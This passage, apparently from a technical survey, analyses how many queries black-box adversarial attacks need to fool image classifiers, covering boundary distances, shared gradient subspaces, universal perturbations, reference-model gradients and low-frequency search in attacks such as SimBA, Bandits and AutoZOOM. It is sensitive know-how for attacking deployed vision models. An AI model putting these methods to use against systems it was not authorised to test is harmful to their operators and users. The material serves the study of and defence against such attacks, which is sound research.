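A linear classifier with the same boundary distance would have just as many adversarial dimensions, so finding 44 of them is not evidence of something special inside the network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes the set as a cone rather than a subspace because a perturbation of zero is not adversarial. For a linear loss, the cone consists of all directions close enough to −g. The paper's method also works for ℓ∞ budgets, and on a standard Inception v3 it found more than 50 orthogonal directions for 30% of the images.

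### Measured boundary distances

The formula squares r, so errors in r matter a good deal. Researchers estimate r with minimum-norm attacks, white-box methods that look for the smallest change that alters the label. Every such attack gives only an upper bound on r, because it may miss a smaller change (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, *Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026). Estimates of r, and therefore of the number of directions, tend to be too high.

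The measured distance to the boundary can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) compared seven attacks on a standard ResNet-50. DeepFool, which repeatedly makes a local linear approximation of the classifier and steps to the approximation's boundary, gave a median distance of 0.31. Three other attacks gave 0.10, and SuperDeepFool, the attack introduced in the paper, gave 0.09. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, reducing the distance from 0.31 to 0.09 lowers the predicted number of directions from 579 to 49.

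The table uses the smallest median for each network. The MNIST and Inception v3 distances come from Rony and colleagues, and the other two from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues.

| Network and dataset | Input dimension | Median distance (ℓ2) | Directions needed with an ℓ2 budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 784 | 1.39 | 61 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.09 | 1 |
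| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.09 | 49 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.27 | 782 |

For Inception v3, the formula predicts that Bandits, which uses two queries per direction, needs about 1,564 queries. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues with the same budget, Bandits averaged 1,486. The calculation is too rough to expect such close agreement, because it compares a median image with an average over successful attacks and ignores the gradient information that Bandits uses. Another attack that Rony and colleagues ran gave a median distance of 0.32, which would raise the prediction to about 2,200 queries.

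### A fixed budget per pixel value

Many experiments limit the change to each pixel value instead of the total length. If every value moves by e, the ℓ2 length of the change is e√d, which grows with the image. Putting this into the formula as ε gives

k ≈ d · r²/(e²d) = (r/e)²

and the input dimension has disappeared. Here r is still the ℓ2 boundary distance. An attacker who moves every value by exactly e, against the sign of the estimated gradient, needs another factor of π/2. The estimate consists mostly of random error, so its entries behave like normal variables, and keeping only their signs costs the same as before.

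The dimension cancels only if r stays constant as images grow. In the table, the CIFAR-10 network and ResNet-50 have the same median distance, although the ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values. The other two rows show that r can also differ a lot between networks and datasets. There is no mathematical reason for r to stay constant. If an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, and the classifier first averages each block, then r doubles and the number of directions grows fourfold, as d does.

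With e = 0.05 and r = 0.27, the formula with the extra π/2 predicts only about 46 directions on Inception v3, or 92 queries at two per direction. NES averaged 1,735 queries in that setting, and even Square Attack needed 197. If slack were the only factor, these attacks would need far fewer queries than they do. NES wastes measurements by starting each estimate afresh, but the linear model is also unlikely to hold well here. The full budget has an ℓ2 length of about 26, nearly 100 times the boundary distance. On a standard Inception v3, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports an average cosine of 0.13 between the perturbations from a single gradient step and from several steps. If the loss were linear over the whole range, the two would point the same way.

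### The CIFAR-10 experiment with random subspaces

Slack also suggests a different reading of an experiment by Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) in *Subspace Attack*. They ran the Bandits attack against a wide residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with at most 2,000 queries per image. For each image, they drew m random orthogonal directions from the 3,072-dimensional input space and restricted the attack to combinations of those directions. Raising m above 500 barely changed the failure rate or the mean and median query counts. At m = 2,000, the failure rate was about 10%, much the same as in the full space. Yan and colleagues took this as evidence that the problem may have a lower intrinsic dimension than one would suspect.

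A random subspace can't show whether a network's gradients lie in a low-dimensional subspace, because it contains no information about the network. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture 500/3,072 of the gradients' squared length on average, about 16%, whether the gradients all lay in one 50-dimensional subspace or pointed in every possible direction.

Budget slack does predict the plateau. The attack could change each value by 8/255, which adds up to an ℓ2 length of 1.74. For a linear loss, 500 random dimensions are enough whenever

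r ≤ √(2/π) · √(500/3,072) · 1.74 ≈ 0.56

On a WRN-28-10, a network of the same family, Rony and colleagues combined three attacks and left only 0.1% of test images correctly classified within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. So nearly every image meets the condition at m = 500, and raising m further would add few others. At m = 100, the limit falls to 0.25. The median distance on that network was 0.12, so a typical image would still be vulnerable, but the attack would start to fail on images farther from the boundary. The margin is smaller on other networks. For a different standard CIFAR-10 model, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) lists an average ℓ2 distance of 0.21 and an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.006, about a fifth of the budget Yan and colleagues allowed.

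The query counts stay flat as the subspace dimension m changes because 100 random directions inside a random 500-dimensional subspace are just 100 random directions in the full space. Their alignment with the gradient depends on the number of measurements and hardly at all on m. Testing whether gradients share a special subspace requires search directions that carry information about the network, as the gradients of other models might.

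Slack explains only part of the results in this experiment. At the median distance of 0.12, the formula gives only about 23 directions, but in the paper's main comparison, a version of Bandits needed a median of 266 queries on the wide residual network with the same budget. In the random-subspace experiment, about a tenth of the attacks failed even with no restriction on the search space.

### Checking the formula against SimBA

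SimBA is a useful test because it is so simple. After T kept steps of size α, a linear loss has fallen by αT · √(2/π) · |g|/√d. The label changes when this drop reaches r|g|, which gives

T ≈ (r/α) · √(πd/2)

With α = 0.2 and d = 150,528, T is about 2,431 times r. Guo and colleagues report a median of 944 queries on ResNet-50, with between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per step. At 1.45 queries per step, T is about 651, so r ≈ 0.27.

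Other numbers in the same paper suggest a smaller r. If SimBA had kept all 651 steps, the change would have a length of 5.1, but the average length was 3.98, which corresponds to 396 kept steps and r ≈ 0.16. Some of the 651 updates were probably directions that SimBA tried and dropped, because only 73% of the pixel directions lowered the probability of the correct class when added or subtracted. Keeping 73% of the 651 would give 475 steps and r ≈ 0.20. These estimates mix medians with averages, so r can only be placed roughly between 0.16 and 0.27.

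The smallest distance r measured for a ResNet-50 is 0.09. From this value, the formula predicts 219 steps, or about 317 queries, which is a third of the observed median. That is reasonably close for a prediction about a search in 150,528 dimensions that uses only one measured number. But the factor of three needs an explanation, and a better measurement of r would only make it larger, since the true distance can't be greater than 0.09.

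Some of the gap may come from SimBA's use of single pixel values as search directions. The formula assumes random directions, which all have similar slopes. If the gradient were zero for all but a tenth of the pixel values, most of SimBA's steps would make almost no progress, and the predicted number of steps would rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Real gradients may be less concentrated than that, but the predicted number rises whenever the slopes are more uneven than normally distributed values would be.

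SimBA also wastes queries in ways that it wouldn't if the loss were linear. With a linear loss, either adding a direction or subtracting it would lower the loss, unless the slope was exactly zero. In practice, 27% of the pixel directions failed both ways. A step of 0.2 is also large for a single pixel value, and clipping removes part of it when the value is already close to black or white. SimBA also lowers the probability of the correct class regardless of which other class gains, so part of its progress may go to classes that are far from becoming the top prediction.

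The gradient at the original image may also be a poor guide to the nearest boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine between DeepFool's perturbation and the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which would be 1 for the shortest change. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.89 for LeNet, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10. An attack that follows local slopes may therefore have to move farther than the shortest distance, perhaps closer to DeepFool's 0.31 than to 0.09 on ResNet-50. SimBA's query counts imply values between those two distances.

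This also affects the evidence for the √(d/m) law, because Fawzi and colleagues found their perturbations with a method similar to DeepFool. The ratios for LeNet should be reliable, since DeepFool comes close to the shortest change on that network. For the VGG networks, the method may have overestimated the distances in the full space and the subspace by different amounts, so a ratio of 1.04 is weaker evidence about the true shortest distances.

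## Whether gradients at different images share a small subspace

The formula k ≈ d · (r/ε)² assumes the gradient could point anywhere. If the gradients at most images lay largely within the same few hundred dimensions, an attacker who searched only there would need far fewer queries. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) similarly proposed that a low-dimensional subspace contains most of the directions perpendicular to the decision boundary near natural images.

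The number of adversarial directions at a single image, which depends on the perturbation budget, doesn't show whether gradients at different images share a small subspace. Tsuzuku (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, notes that Tramèr and colleagues expected the perturbations that transfer between models to form a high-dimensional subspace. This is compatible with gradients sharing a small one. With a budget of 10r, a linear classifier has 100 orthogonal adversarial directions at each image, even though its gradient is the same everywhere. A classifier whose gradients at different images were unrelated, and together filled the whole space, could also have 100 at each image.

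### Measuring what gradients have in common

Let η be the gradient at an image divided by its length, so that only the direction remains. The gradient covariance is the average over images of the matrix ηηᵀ:

C = average of ηηᵀ

For any unit vector v, vᵀCv is the average squared cosine between v and the gradients. The first eigenvector of C is the direction with the highest average, and its eigenvalue λ₁ is that average. Each later eigenvector has the highest average among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to 1 because the squared cosines between any gradient and a full set of orthogonal directions add up to 1.

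The sum of the k largest eigenvalues, s_k, is therefore the average share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the span of the top k eigenvectors. No k-dimensional subspace holds a larger average share. If gradients pointed in all directions equally often, s_k would be k/d, the same as for a random subspace. The effective rank of C, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is 1/λ₁.

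Suppose three images have the gradient directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). The top eigenvector of C is the first axis, and the eigenvalues are 0.76, 0.24 and 0, so s₁ = 0.76, s₂ = 1, and the effective rank is about 1.3.

An ordinary covariance matrix would be misleading here because computing it involves first subtracting the mean direction. Subtracting it would reduce the first eigenvalue from 0.76 to about 0.01 and make the second axis the top eigenvector, although that axis holds only 24% of the squared length.

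A known shared subspace changes the query formula. A random direction inside it has an average squared cosine of s_k/k with the gradient, compared with 1/d in the full space. The number of directions an attacker has to measure becomes

m ≈ (k/s_k) · (r/ε)²

as long as s_k is at least (r/ε)². With k = 1,000, s_k = 0.5 and a budget of 10r, m is 20, compared with 1,505 for a search of the full space. Even if the subspace held only 5% of the squared length, 200 directions would do.

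### Adversarially viable subspaces

An average share can hide large differences between images. A value of s_k = 0.9 could mean that every gradient has 90% of its squared length in the subspace, or that nine gradients in ten lie entirely inside it and the tenth entirely outside. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) therefore defines a property by the fraction of images that meet a threshold. A subspace is adversarially (α, δ)-viable if, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of images, the part of η inside the subspace has length at least α. For a linear loss, an attacker who measures the whole subspace gets an alignment of at least α on those images.

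Their theorem shows that, for any α below √s_k, the span of the top k eigenvectors is viable with

δ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²)

The proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the fraction of images for which the part inside has length at least α. Those images contribute at most 1 each to the average squared length, and the others at most α², so

s_k ≤ p + (1 − p)α²

Solving for p gives the theorem. With s_k = 0.9 and α = 0.5, δ is 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13, so at least half of the gradient's length lies in the subspace for about 87% of images. A random subspace would need roughly d/4 dimensions (37,632 for a 224 × 224 colour image) to hold half the length.

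Dohmatob and colleagues then used viability to derive a lower bound on the fraction of images on which an attacker can fool the classifier with changes confined to the subspace. For a linear loss, a budget ε suffices whenever L/|g| ≤ αε. If the loss curves smoothly and the budget is small enough relative to the curvature, the curvature cancels at most half of the drop a linear loss would give, so L/|g| ≤ αε/2 still suffices. The bound is the fraction of images that meet this condition, minus both δ and the fraction of images with very weak gradients.

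The experiments tested the theory on three networks, each solving a two-class problem with 784 inputs. Two were small networks on simulated data, one untrained and one with only its output layer trained. The third was a fully trained LeNet that separated handwritten zeros from eights. In all three, the largest eigenvalue computed from the gradients at 1,000 examples was much larger than the rest. The top eigenvector, applied as a single perturbation to separate test images, fooled the network on more of them than the bound required.

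These experiments confirm the bound but are weak evidence about ImageNet. A network that separates only two digits has one boundary, so a dominant direction is less surprising than it would be with 1,000 classes. Dohmatob and colleagues also subtracted the mean gradient direction in this experiment. The theorem still holds, because subtracting the mean can only lower the measured share, but the bound can become useless, as it does for a linear classifier, where the matrix left after subtraction is zero.

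### What a linear classifier's attacker gains

For a linear classifier, L(x) = w·x − b on one side of the boundary, so the gradient is w at every image there. C therefore has rank one, the lowest possible for nonzero gradients, and s₁ = 1.

An attacker who doesn't know w gains nothing from this on the first image. The formula for random directions doesn't depend on the gradients at other images, so with a budget of 10r the attacker still needs about 1,505 directions.

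The attacker can reuse the old estimate on the second image. If that image is equally far from the boundary, a step along the estimate changes its label without new measurements. Attacking 1,000 such images separately would take about 1.5 million queries, while an attacker who kept the estimate would need roughly 2,500. If a later image were twice as far from the boundary, the attack would need four times as many directions, a quarter of which the attacker would already have.

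NES draws its search directions at random and reuses nothing from earlier images, so a shared subspace can't explain why it needs fewer queries than the worst-case bounds predict. A shared subspace can help only an attack that chooses its directions using some information about that subspace, whether from earlier images, another model, or general knowledge of what image gradients look like.

The subspace can be estimated from a fairly small sample of gradients. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) showed in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* that the number of gradients needed to estimate the top eigenvector grows with the effective rank times log d, provided the first eigenvalue is well separated from the second. Gradients from 64 images were enough for their attack on ImageNet networks. But they computed those gradients with full access to the network.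 A black-box attacker who measured 64 gradients one coordinate at a time would need about 9.6 million queries.

### Perturbations that work on most images

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that fools a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such perturbations by going through 10,000 training images in turn. Whenever the current perturbation failed to fool the network, they added the smallest further change that did, then cut the result back to a size limit. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new ImageNet images, depending on the network. If the gradients at different images were unrelated, no single vector this small could change so many labels.

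To look for the shared directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the smallest perturbation they could find for each of many images, scaled each to length one, and stacked them in a matrix. The squared singular values of this matrix, divided by the number of images, are the eigenvalues of C computed with boundary normals instead of loss gradients. For CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, the singular values fell off much faster than for random vectors.

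A fast decline in the singular values doesn't by itself show that gradients share a small subspace, since any 500 gradients fit exactly into 500 dimensions whether or not they are related. The subspace also has to work on new images. "Universal adversarial perturbations" tested this by drawing a random vector of ℓ2 length 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, from the span of the top 100 singular vectors. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images that had not been used to find the subspace. A random vector of the same length from the full space fooled it on 10%, while the paper's optimized universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

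These figures allow a rough estimate of s₁₀₀. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put √d · r at about 20,000 for most images, which makes r about 51 on the same scale, so the vector's length was 39 times r. For a linear loss, the vector works if its cosine with the boundary normal has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1/39. Half of all random vectors have the wrong sign, so the success rate can't exceed 50%. The 38% rate is close to that maximum and implies that s₁₀₀ is about 0.7.

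However, the same calculation predicts that random vectors from the full space would almost never succeed, but 10% did. If almost any vector of this length changes the classification of about a tenth of the images, the estimate for s₁₀₀ drops to about 0.27. With 1,000 classes, an image may also have several boundaries close enough to cross, which would lower the estimate further. Still, 100 random dimensions would hold less than 0.1% of the squared length, so the subspace almost certainly carries information about the network.

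The shared subspace also has more than a few dimensions. "Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computed five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, each from a different shuffling of the training images, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. So at least five nearly perpendicular directions each fool the network on most images.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the spectral measurement for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using loss gradients, gradient signs and DeepFool perturbations. The singular values dropped similarly for all three, with both 500 and 10,000 images. They also proved a guarantee for universal perturbations along the top eigenvector, two years before the more general theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues. The earlier guarantee is useful only when λ₁ is close to 1. Its proof lets the sign of the perturbation depend on the image, so it guarantees only half the stated success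 rate for a single fixed vector. This hardly matters to an attacker with query access, who can try both signs.

*Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) uses a related analysis to find the directions that contribute most to a function's variation, and produces universal perturbations with about 20% higher success than earlier methods. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that the singular values also decay quickly on MNIST, but more slowly for an adversarially trained model. This suggests that the more robust network has a larger shared subspace, though MNIST is a very simple dataset.

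*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) provides less direct evidence, although Dohmatob and colleagues cite it as support for using gradient eigenvectors. Khrulkov and Oseledets searched for a perturbation that changes the output of a hidden layer as much as possible across a batch of images. With a batch of 64 images, their best perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%.

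Such a perturbation shows that a hidden layer is sensitive to the same direction at many images. The loss gradient also depends on how later layers process the resulting change in that layer's output, which they could amplify at one image and suppress at another. In their tests, a layer with a larger singular value didn't necessarily give a higher fooling rate.

### Why a network would reuse the same directions

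Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, propose that images share these directions because networks use them to classify. For each class, they found images near its boundary, averaged the boundary's curvature there, and took the most curved directions. They then moved many images along one direction at a time and recorded the class scores.

On CIFAR-10, moving images of many kinds along one such direction made the network classify them as frogs. The frog score followed nearly the same curve for most images, only shifted up or down. Its slope along that direction therefore depended mostly on an image's position along it and much less on the rest of the image. Moving images along the flattest directions barely changed any score.

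Jetley and colleagues also projected the images onto chosen subspaces. The network often reached most of its normal accuracy with a relatively small number of highly curved directions. Singular vectors of stacked DeepFool perturbations gave the same pattern. DeepFool found short perturbations when confined to the directions that mattered for classification, but needed much longer ones in the remaining directions.

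If this is right, the shared subspace comes as much from the training data and the task as from any one network, and other networks should have a similar one. Universal perturbations are some evidence for this. The perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 also fooled five other networks, each on more than 53% of images.

### The gradients that were not sparse

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the gradients of a standard Inception v3 at 5,000 ImageNet images were sparse in three bases: single pixel values, wavelets (short wave patterns at different positions and scales), and a basis built by principal component analysis. For each gradient, they measured how much of its ℓ2 weight was in its k largest components. The gradients were not significantly sparse in any of these bases, though the researchers noted that they might be in some other basis.

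Sparsity and low rank are different properties, however. A gradient is sparse if a few basis vectors make up most of it, and those vectors may differ from image to image. Low rank requires all the gradients to be combinations of the same few directions, but those directions can involve every pixel. If a linear classifier's weight vector w has 150,528 entries of similar size, its gradients have rank one but are not sparse in pixels. The pixel and wavelet results are therefore not evidence against a shared subspace.

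The principal components are more relevant, but the description of the experiment doesn't specify whether they came from gradients or from images. If they came from gradients, an s_k of 0.9 for some small k would have shown up as strong sparsity, since the top k components would hold 90% of the squared length on average. If they came from images, the result shows only that gradients don't concentrate on the directions in which images vary most.

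Even on the less favourable reading of the finding, a useful subspace could still exist. Methods that reconstruct a sparse gradient from few measurements require a handful of components to hold nearly all of it, whereas an attacker with a budget of 10r needs a subspace that holds only 1% of its squared length. If the top 100 directions held 27% and the rest were spread over tens of thousands of dimensions, the gradient wouldn't look very sparse. But for the subspace spanned by those 100 directions, the formula above gives only about four directions, provided the attacker knows which subspace to search.

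### Borrowing gradients from a reference model

The attacker can look for the right directions in a reference model, which is a model the attacker owns. In *Subspace Attack*, Yan and colleagues choose one of several reference models at random at each step, compute its gradient at the current image, and use that gradient as the search direction. They measure the slope along it with two queries to the attacked model, then use the Bandits method to combine the result with earlier measurements.

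By the slack formula, a single direction with cosine c is equivalent to about c²d random ones. A reference gradient with a cosine of 0.1 would be equivalent to about 1,505 random directions on a 224 × 224 image. It would be enough on its own if the budget were 10r and the loss were linear.

Yan and colleagues compared their method with Bandits, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They allowed each attack at most 10,000 queries per image and reported query counts only for successful attacks.

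| Attacked model | Mean queries, Bandits | Mean queries, Subspace Attack | Median queries, Bandits | Median queries, Subspace Attack | Failure rate, Bandits | Failure rate, Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 887 | 462 | 222 | 96 | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| PNAS-Net, ImageNet | 1,437 | 680 | 552 | 160 | 12.1% | 4.2% |
| SENet, ImageNet | 1,055 | 456 | 300 | 66 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
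| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 713 | 392 | 266 | 60 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

These averages probably understate the savings because the failure rates were lower, as in the comparison of Bandits with NES. The ImageNet reference models were three ResNets trained on 75,000 images that neither the attacked networks nor the test had used. Even against an adversarially trained Inception v3, ordinary reference models reduced the mean number of queries from 931 to 607.

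The savings depend strongly on how well the reference models match the attacked one. Yan and colleagues varied the training data of the CIFAR-10 reference models and used their gradients unaltered. When the reference models were trained on 2,000 separate images, the attack on the wide residual network averaged 519 queries and failed on 9.6% of the test images. With 10,000 images, it averaged 239 queries and failed on 3.2%. When the reference models were trained on the same 50,000 images as the attacked network, the attack averaged 59 queries, with a median of 12, and failed on 1.4%.

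The failures occur when all the reference gradients are nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, so no combination of them helps much. Yan and colleagues added variety by randomly switching off parts of each reference model, which cut the failure rate with 2,000 training images from 9.6% to 0.3%. The number of models mattered less. With this added variety, the attack averaged 400 queries with a single VGG-19 and 392 with five models.

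The attack doesn't require gradients at different images to share a subspace, because it recomputes the reference gradients at every image and step. An exact copy of the attacked network would supply a perfect search direction each time, even if C had full rank. The experiment shows that different networks have related gradients at the same image. Testing for a shared subspace would require extracting fixed directions from the reference model's gradients at some images, then using them to attack another network at different images.

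*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It computes a reference model's gradients on an auxiliary dataset, weights them by how much each part of the image affects the model's decision, and builds a search subspace from the weighted gradients. It reports that these subspaces transfer well between architectures and datasets, and suggests that models trained on natural images learn similar low-level features.

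But "low rank" may refer there to each perturbation as a matrix of pixels, since the paper describes an r × r subspace of an m × n space, where r is a small number of dimensions and not the boundary distance. A perturbation can have low rank in that sense without having anything in common with perturbations of other images. A change to one pixel is a matrix of rank one, yet changes to different pixels at different images can together span the whole input space. If the method uses the same r row patterns and r column patterns for all images, it defines a shared subspace with r² dimensions per colour channel. Its success would then support the idea that gradients share directions, but wouldn't measure how much of the gradient lies in that subspace.

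## Query savings from smooth and low-frequency perturbations

An attacker without a reference model can still guess the gradient's rough direction. If neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, a change that varies slowly across the image should align with the gradient better than independent noise at each pixel does. Attackers build such changes from cosine waves or square tiles, or by enlarging a small noise image.

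### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves. For a row of four pixels, it uses four orthonormal waves. Multiplying the row by a wave, entry by entry, and adding the products gives the amount of that wave in the row. The table shows this calculation for a smooth row and an alternating one.

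| Wave | Values at the four pixels | Amount in (4, 3, 1, 0) | Amount in (1, −1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 4.00 | 0 |
| slow | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | 3.15 | 0.77 |
| faster | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| fastest | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 | −0.22 | 1.85 |

The squared amounts add up to the row's squared length, or energy, by the Pythagorean theorem. The two slowest waves account for 99.8% of the smooth row's energy but only 15% of the alternating row's.

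Each two-dimensional wave in an image is the product of one wave along the rows and one along the columns, and each colour channel has its own set. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 waves. Keeping the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each axis leaves 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 of them, a sixteenth of the dimensions.

Tiling gives a similar space without cosines. The attacker divides the image into square tiles and changes all the pixels in a tile by the same amount. With 4 × 4 tiles, a 224 × 224 colour image again has 9,408 free values. In the four-pixel example, tiles two pixels wide turn the smooth row into (3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps 96% of its energy, and turn the alternating row into zeros. Tiles have sharp edges, so they contain some high frequencies. Bilinear enlargement, which ZOO uses on its small noise image, blends neighbouring values and avoids these edges.

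### When a smaller space saves queries

Searching fewer dimensions saves nothing by itself, as the random-subspace experiment on CIFAR-10 showed. For a linear loss, the earlier formula for a known subspace gives

saving factor = s / (k/d)

where k is the number of dimensions kept and s is the share of the gradient's energy they hold. The subspace saves queries only if s is larger than k/d. For the 9,408 lowest waves, the break-even share is 6.25%. A share of 50% would reduce the number of directions eightfold, and the largest possible reduction is sixteenfold. The subspace must also hold at least (r/ε)² of the energy, or no change inside it reaches the boundary within the budget.

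The factor of 8 above applies to an attacker who measures many slopes before making one move. SimBA takes steps of fixed length, and its progress per step depends on the typical slope along a search direction, which grows only with the square root of s/k. It therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. Roughly the same holds for NES when its step length and number of queries per step are fixed.

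Replacing every value in a tile with the tile's average projects the gradient onto the tile space. The cosine between the original and tiled gradients is √s, where s is the share of the gradient's squared norm that the projection keeps, so comparing the two gradients measures s directly. Tiles of 4 × 4 cut the dimension by a factor of 16, so they save queries when s is above 1/16, or the cosine is above 0.25. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues compared ImageNet gradients with their tiled versions and used the similarity to justify tiling in their Bandits attack. Adding tiles cut the attack's average query count over all images on Inception v3 by 44% under ℓ∞ and by 36% under ℓ2.

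### How much of the gradient is low-frequency

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested the low-frequency space without any search algorithm. They added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded how often a ResNet-50 changed its label. Noise from the full space changed the label least often, and noise containing only about the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis, which leaves 2,352 dimensions, changed it most often. Every noise vector in a comparison had the same length, so the difference must come from the direction of the noise.

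They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that looks for small label-changing perturbations, inside low-frequency spaces of different sizes.

| Dimensions | Mean squared change per value | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (full space) | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
| 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

For a linear loss, confining the attack to a subspace multiplies the squared length of the shortest successful change by 1/s, where s is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. With a 2,352-dimensional subspace, the squared length of the change grew by a factor of 2.5, which gives s ≈ 0.40. A random subspace of that size would have s ≈ 0.016 and multiply the squared length of the change by 64.

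The 40% is a rough figure because the attack did not find the shortest changes, and it may have overshot them by different amounts in different spaces. In the full space, its changes had a typical length of about 2, far above the median boundary distance of 0.09 that other researchers have measured on a ResNet-50.

The benefit also depends on which frequencies the attacker perturbs. Guo, Frank and Weinberger cite work by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, who found that perturbing only the high-frequency components does not bring the same benefit, even though it also reduces the dimension.

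### The same attack with and without low frequencies

The NES experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of low-frequency directions fairly well, because it changed only the distribution of the random directions. The targeted attack on a ResNet-50 had a cap of 100,000 queries, and the low-frequency version kept the lowest half of the frequencies along each axis, or a quarter of the dimensions. The median fell from 22,389 to 12,444 queries, a factor of 1.8, while the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. On a linear loss, keeping a quarter of the dimensions can reduce a fixed-step attack's queries by at most a factor of about 2. The measured reduction was close to that limit, so most of the gradient's energy was probably in the frequencies that were kept.

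The paper's larger headline saving, for the boundary attack, is harder to interpret. This attack uses only the classifier's predicted labels and starts from a heavily changed image, which it gradually moves back towards the original. Its median fell from 4,020 to 1,128 queries, a factor of about 3.6. But the low-frequency version also used a fixed noise step, which reduced the queries per iteration from two to one. That accounts for a factor of two, leaving about 1.8 for everything else, including an automatic choice of the frequency cutoff for each image.

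Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on a ResNet-50 with pixel directions and with DCT waves from the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis. When the attack ran out of these waves, it added waves of somewhat higher frequency. Adding or subtracting a wave lowered the score of the correct class for 98% of the waves, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The median number of queries fell from 944 with pixel directions to 582 with waves.

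The average length of the change also fell, from 3.98 to 3.06, which means the number of kept steps fell from about 396 to 234, a factor of 1.7. Squaring that factor to undo the square root gives a saving factor of 2.9, so the 2,352 waves would hold about 4.5% of the gradient's energy. That is above the break-even share of 1.6% but only about a ninth of the estimate from the white-box attack. SimBA gives every wave the same step, so it would gain less than the total suggests if a few waves held most of the low-frequency energy.

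The comparison varies the size of the change to each pixel value as well as the frequency. A step of 0.2 changes a single pixel value by 51 brightness levels, while the same step along a wave changes no value by more than about half a level. The loss is much closer to linear over such small changes, which may explain part of the gap between 98% and 73%. High-frequency waves would have the same advantage, so a run with them would show how much of the saving comes from low frequencies.

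On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels, using waves instead of pixels saved no queries. In targeted attacks, SimBA averaged 322 queries when it changed pixels and 353 when it added waves, and both versions succeeded on every image. Guo and colleagues attribute the lack of savings to the smaller images.

The attack in *GSBAK* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tries to change a classifier's top K predictions at once, and it still draws the noise for its gradient estimates from the low-frequency DCT subspace.

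### What AutoZOOM saves, and where

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting et al., 2018) replaced ZOO's coordinate-by-coordinate gradient estimates with estimates from slopes along random directions. It also searched over a small set of numbers that a decoder expands into a full-size perturbation. The decoder is either bilinear enlargement or the second half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Bilinear enlargement confines the perturbations to a fixed linear subspace, while a trained decoder generally produces a curved set.

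To isolate the effect of the smaller space, they ran the attack both with the autoencoder and over all the input values. The smaller space saved 35–40% of the queries on MNIST, where it kept a quarter of the dimensions, and on CIFAR-10, where it kept a sixteenth. On ImageNet, where it kept 1.15%, they report only a lower bound on the saving, 95%, because the full-space attack never succeeded within its limit of 200,000 queries.

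Tu and colleagues attribute the saving to a smaller search dimension d, which is a factor in the convergence rates of zeroth-order methods. This can't be the whole explanation, because a random subspace also has a smaller d but saves no queries. The decoder must also produce changes that align unusually well with the gradient.

Smooth enlargement seems to be mostly enough on ImageNet. In targeted attacks on 50 images, AutoZOOM averaged 14,229 queries with bilinear enlargement and 13,525 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder helped much more on CIFAR-10, where the averages were 624 and 259 with the same settings.

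AutoZOOM's best-known result is that it used at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO, but this is little evidence of how the search space affects query counts, because both attacks searched the same reduced number of dimensions. On ImageNet, with bilinear enlargement, ZOO averaged 2.2 million queries and AutoZOOM averaged 14,229. The difference comes from how the two attacks estimate and use gradients.

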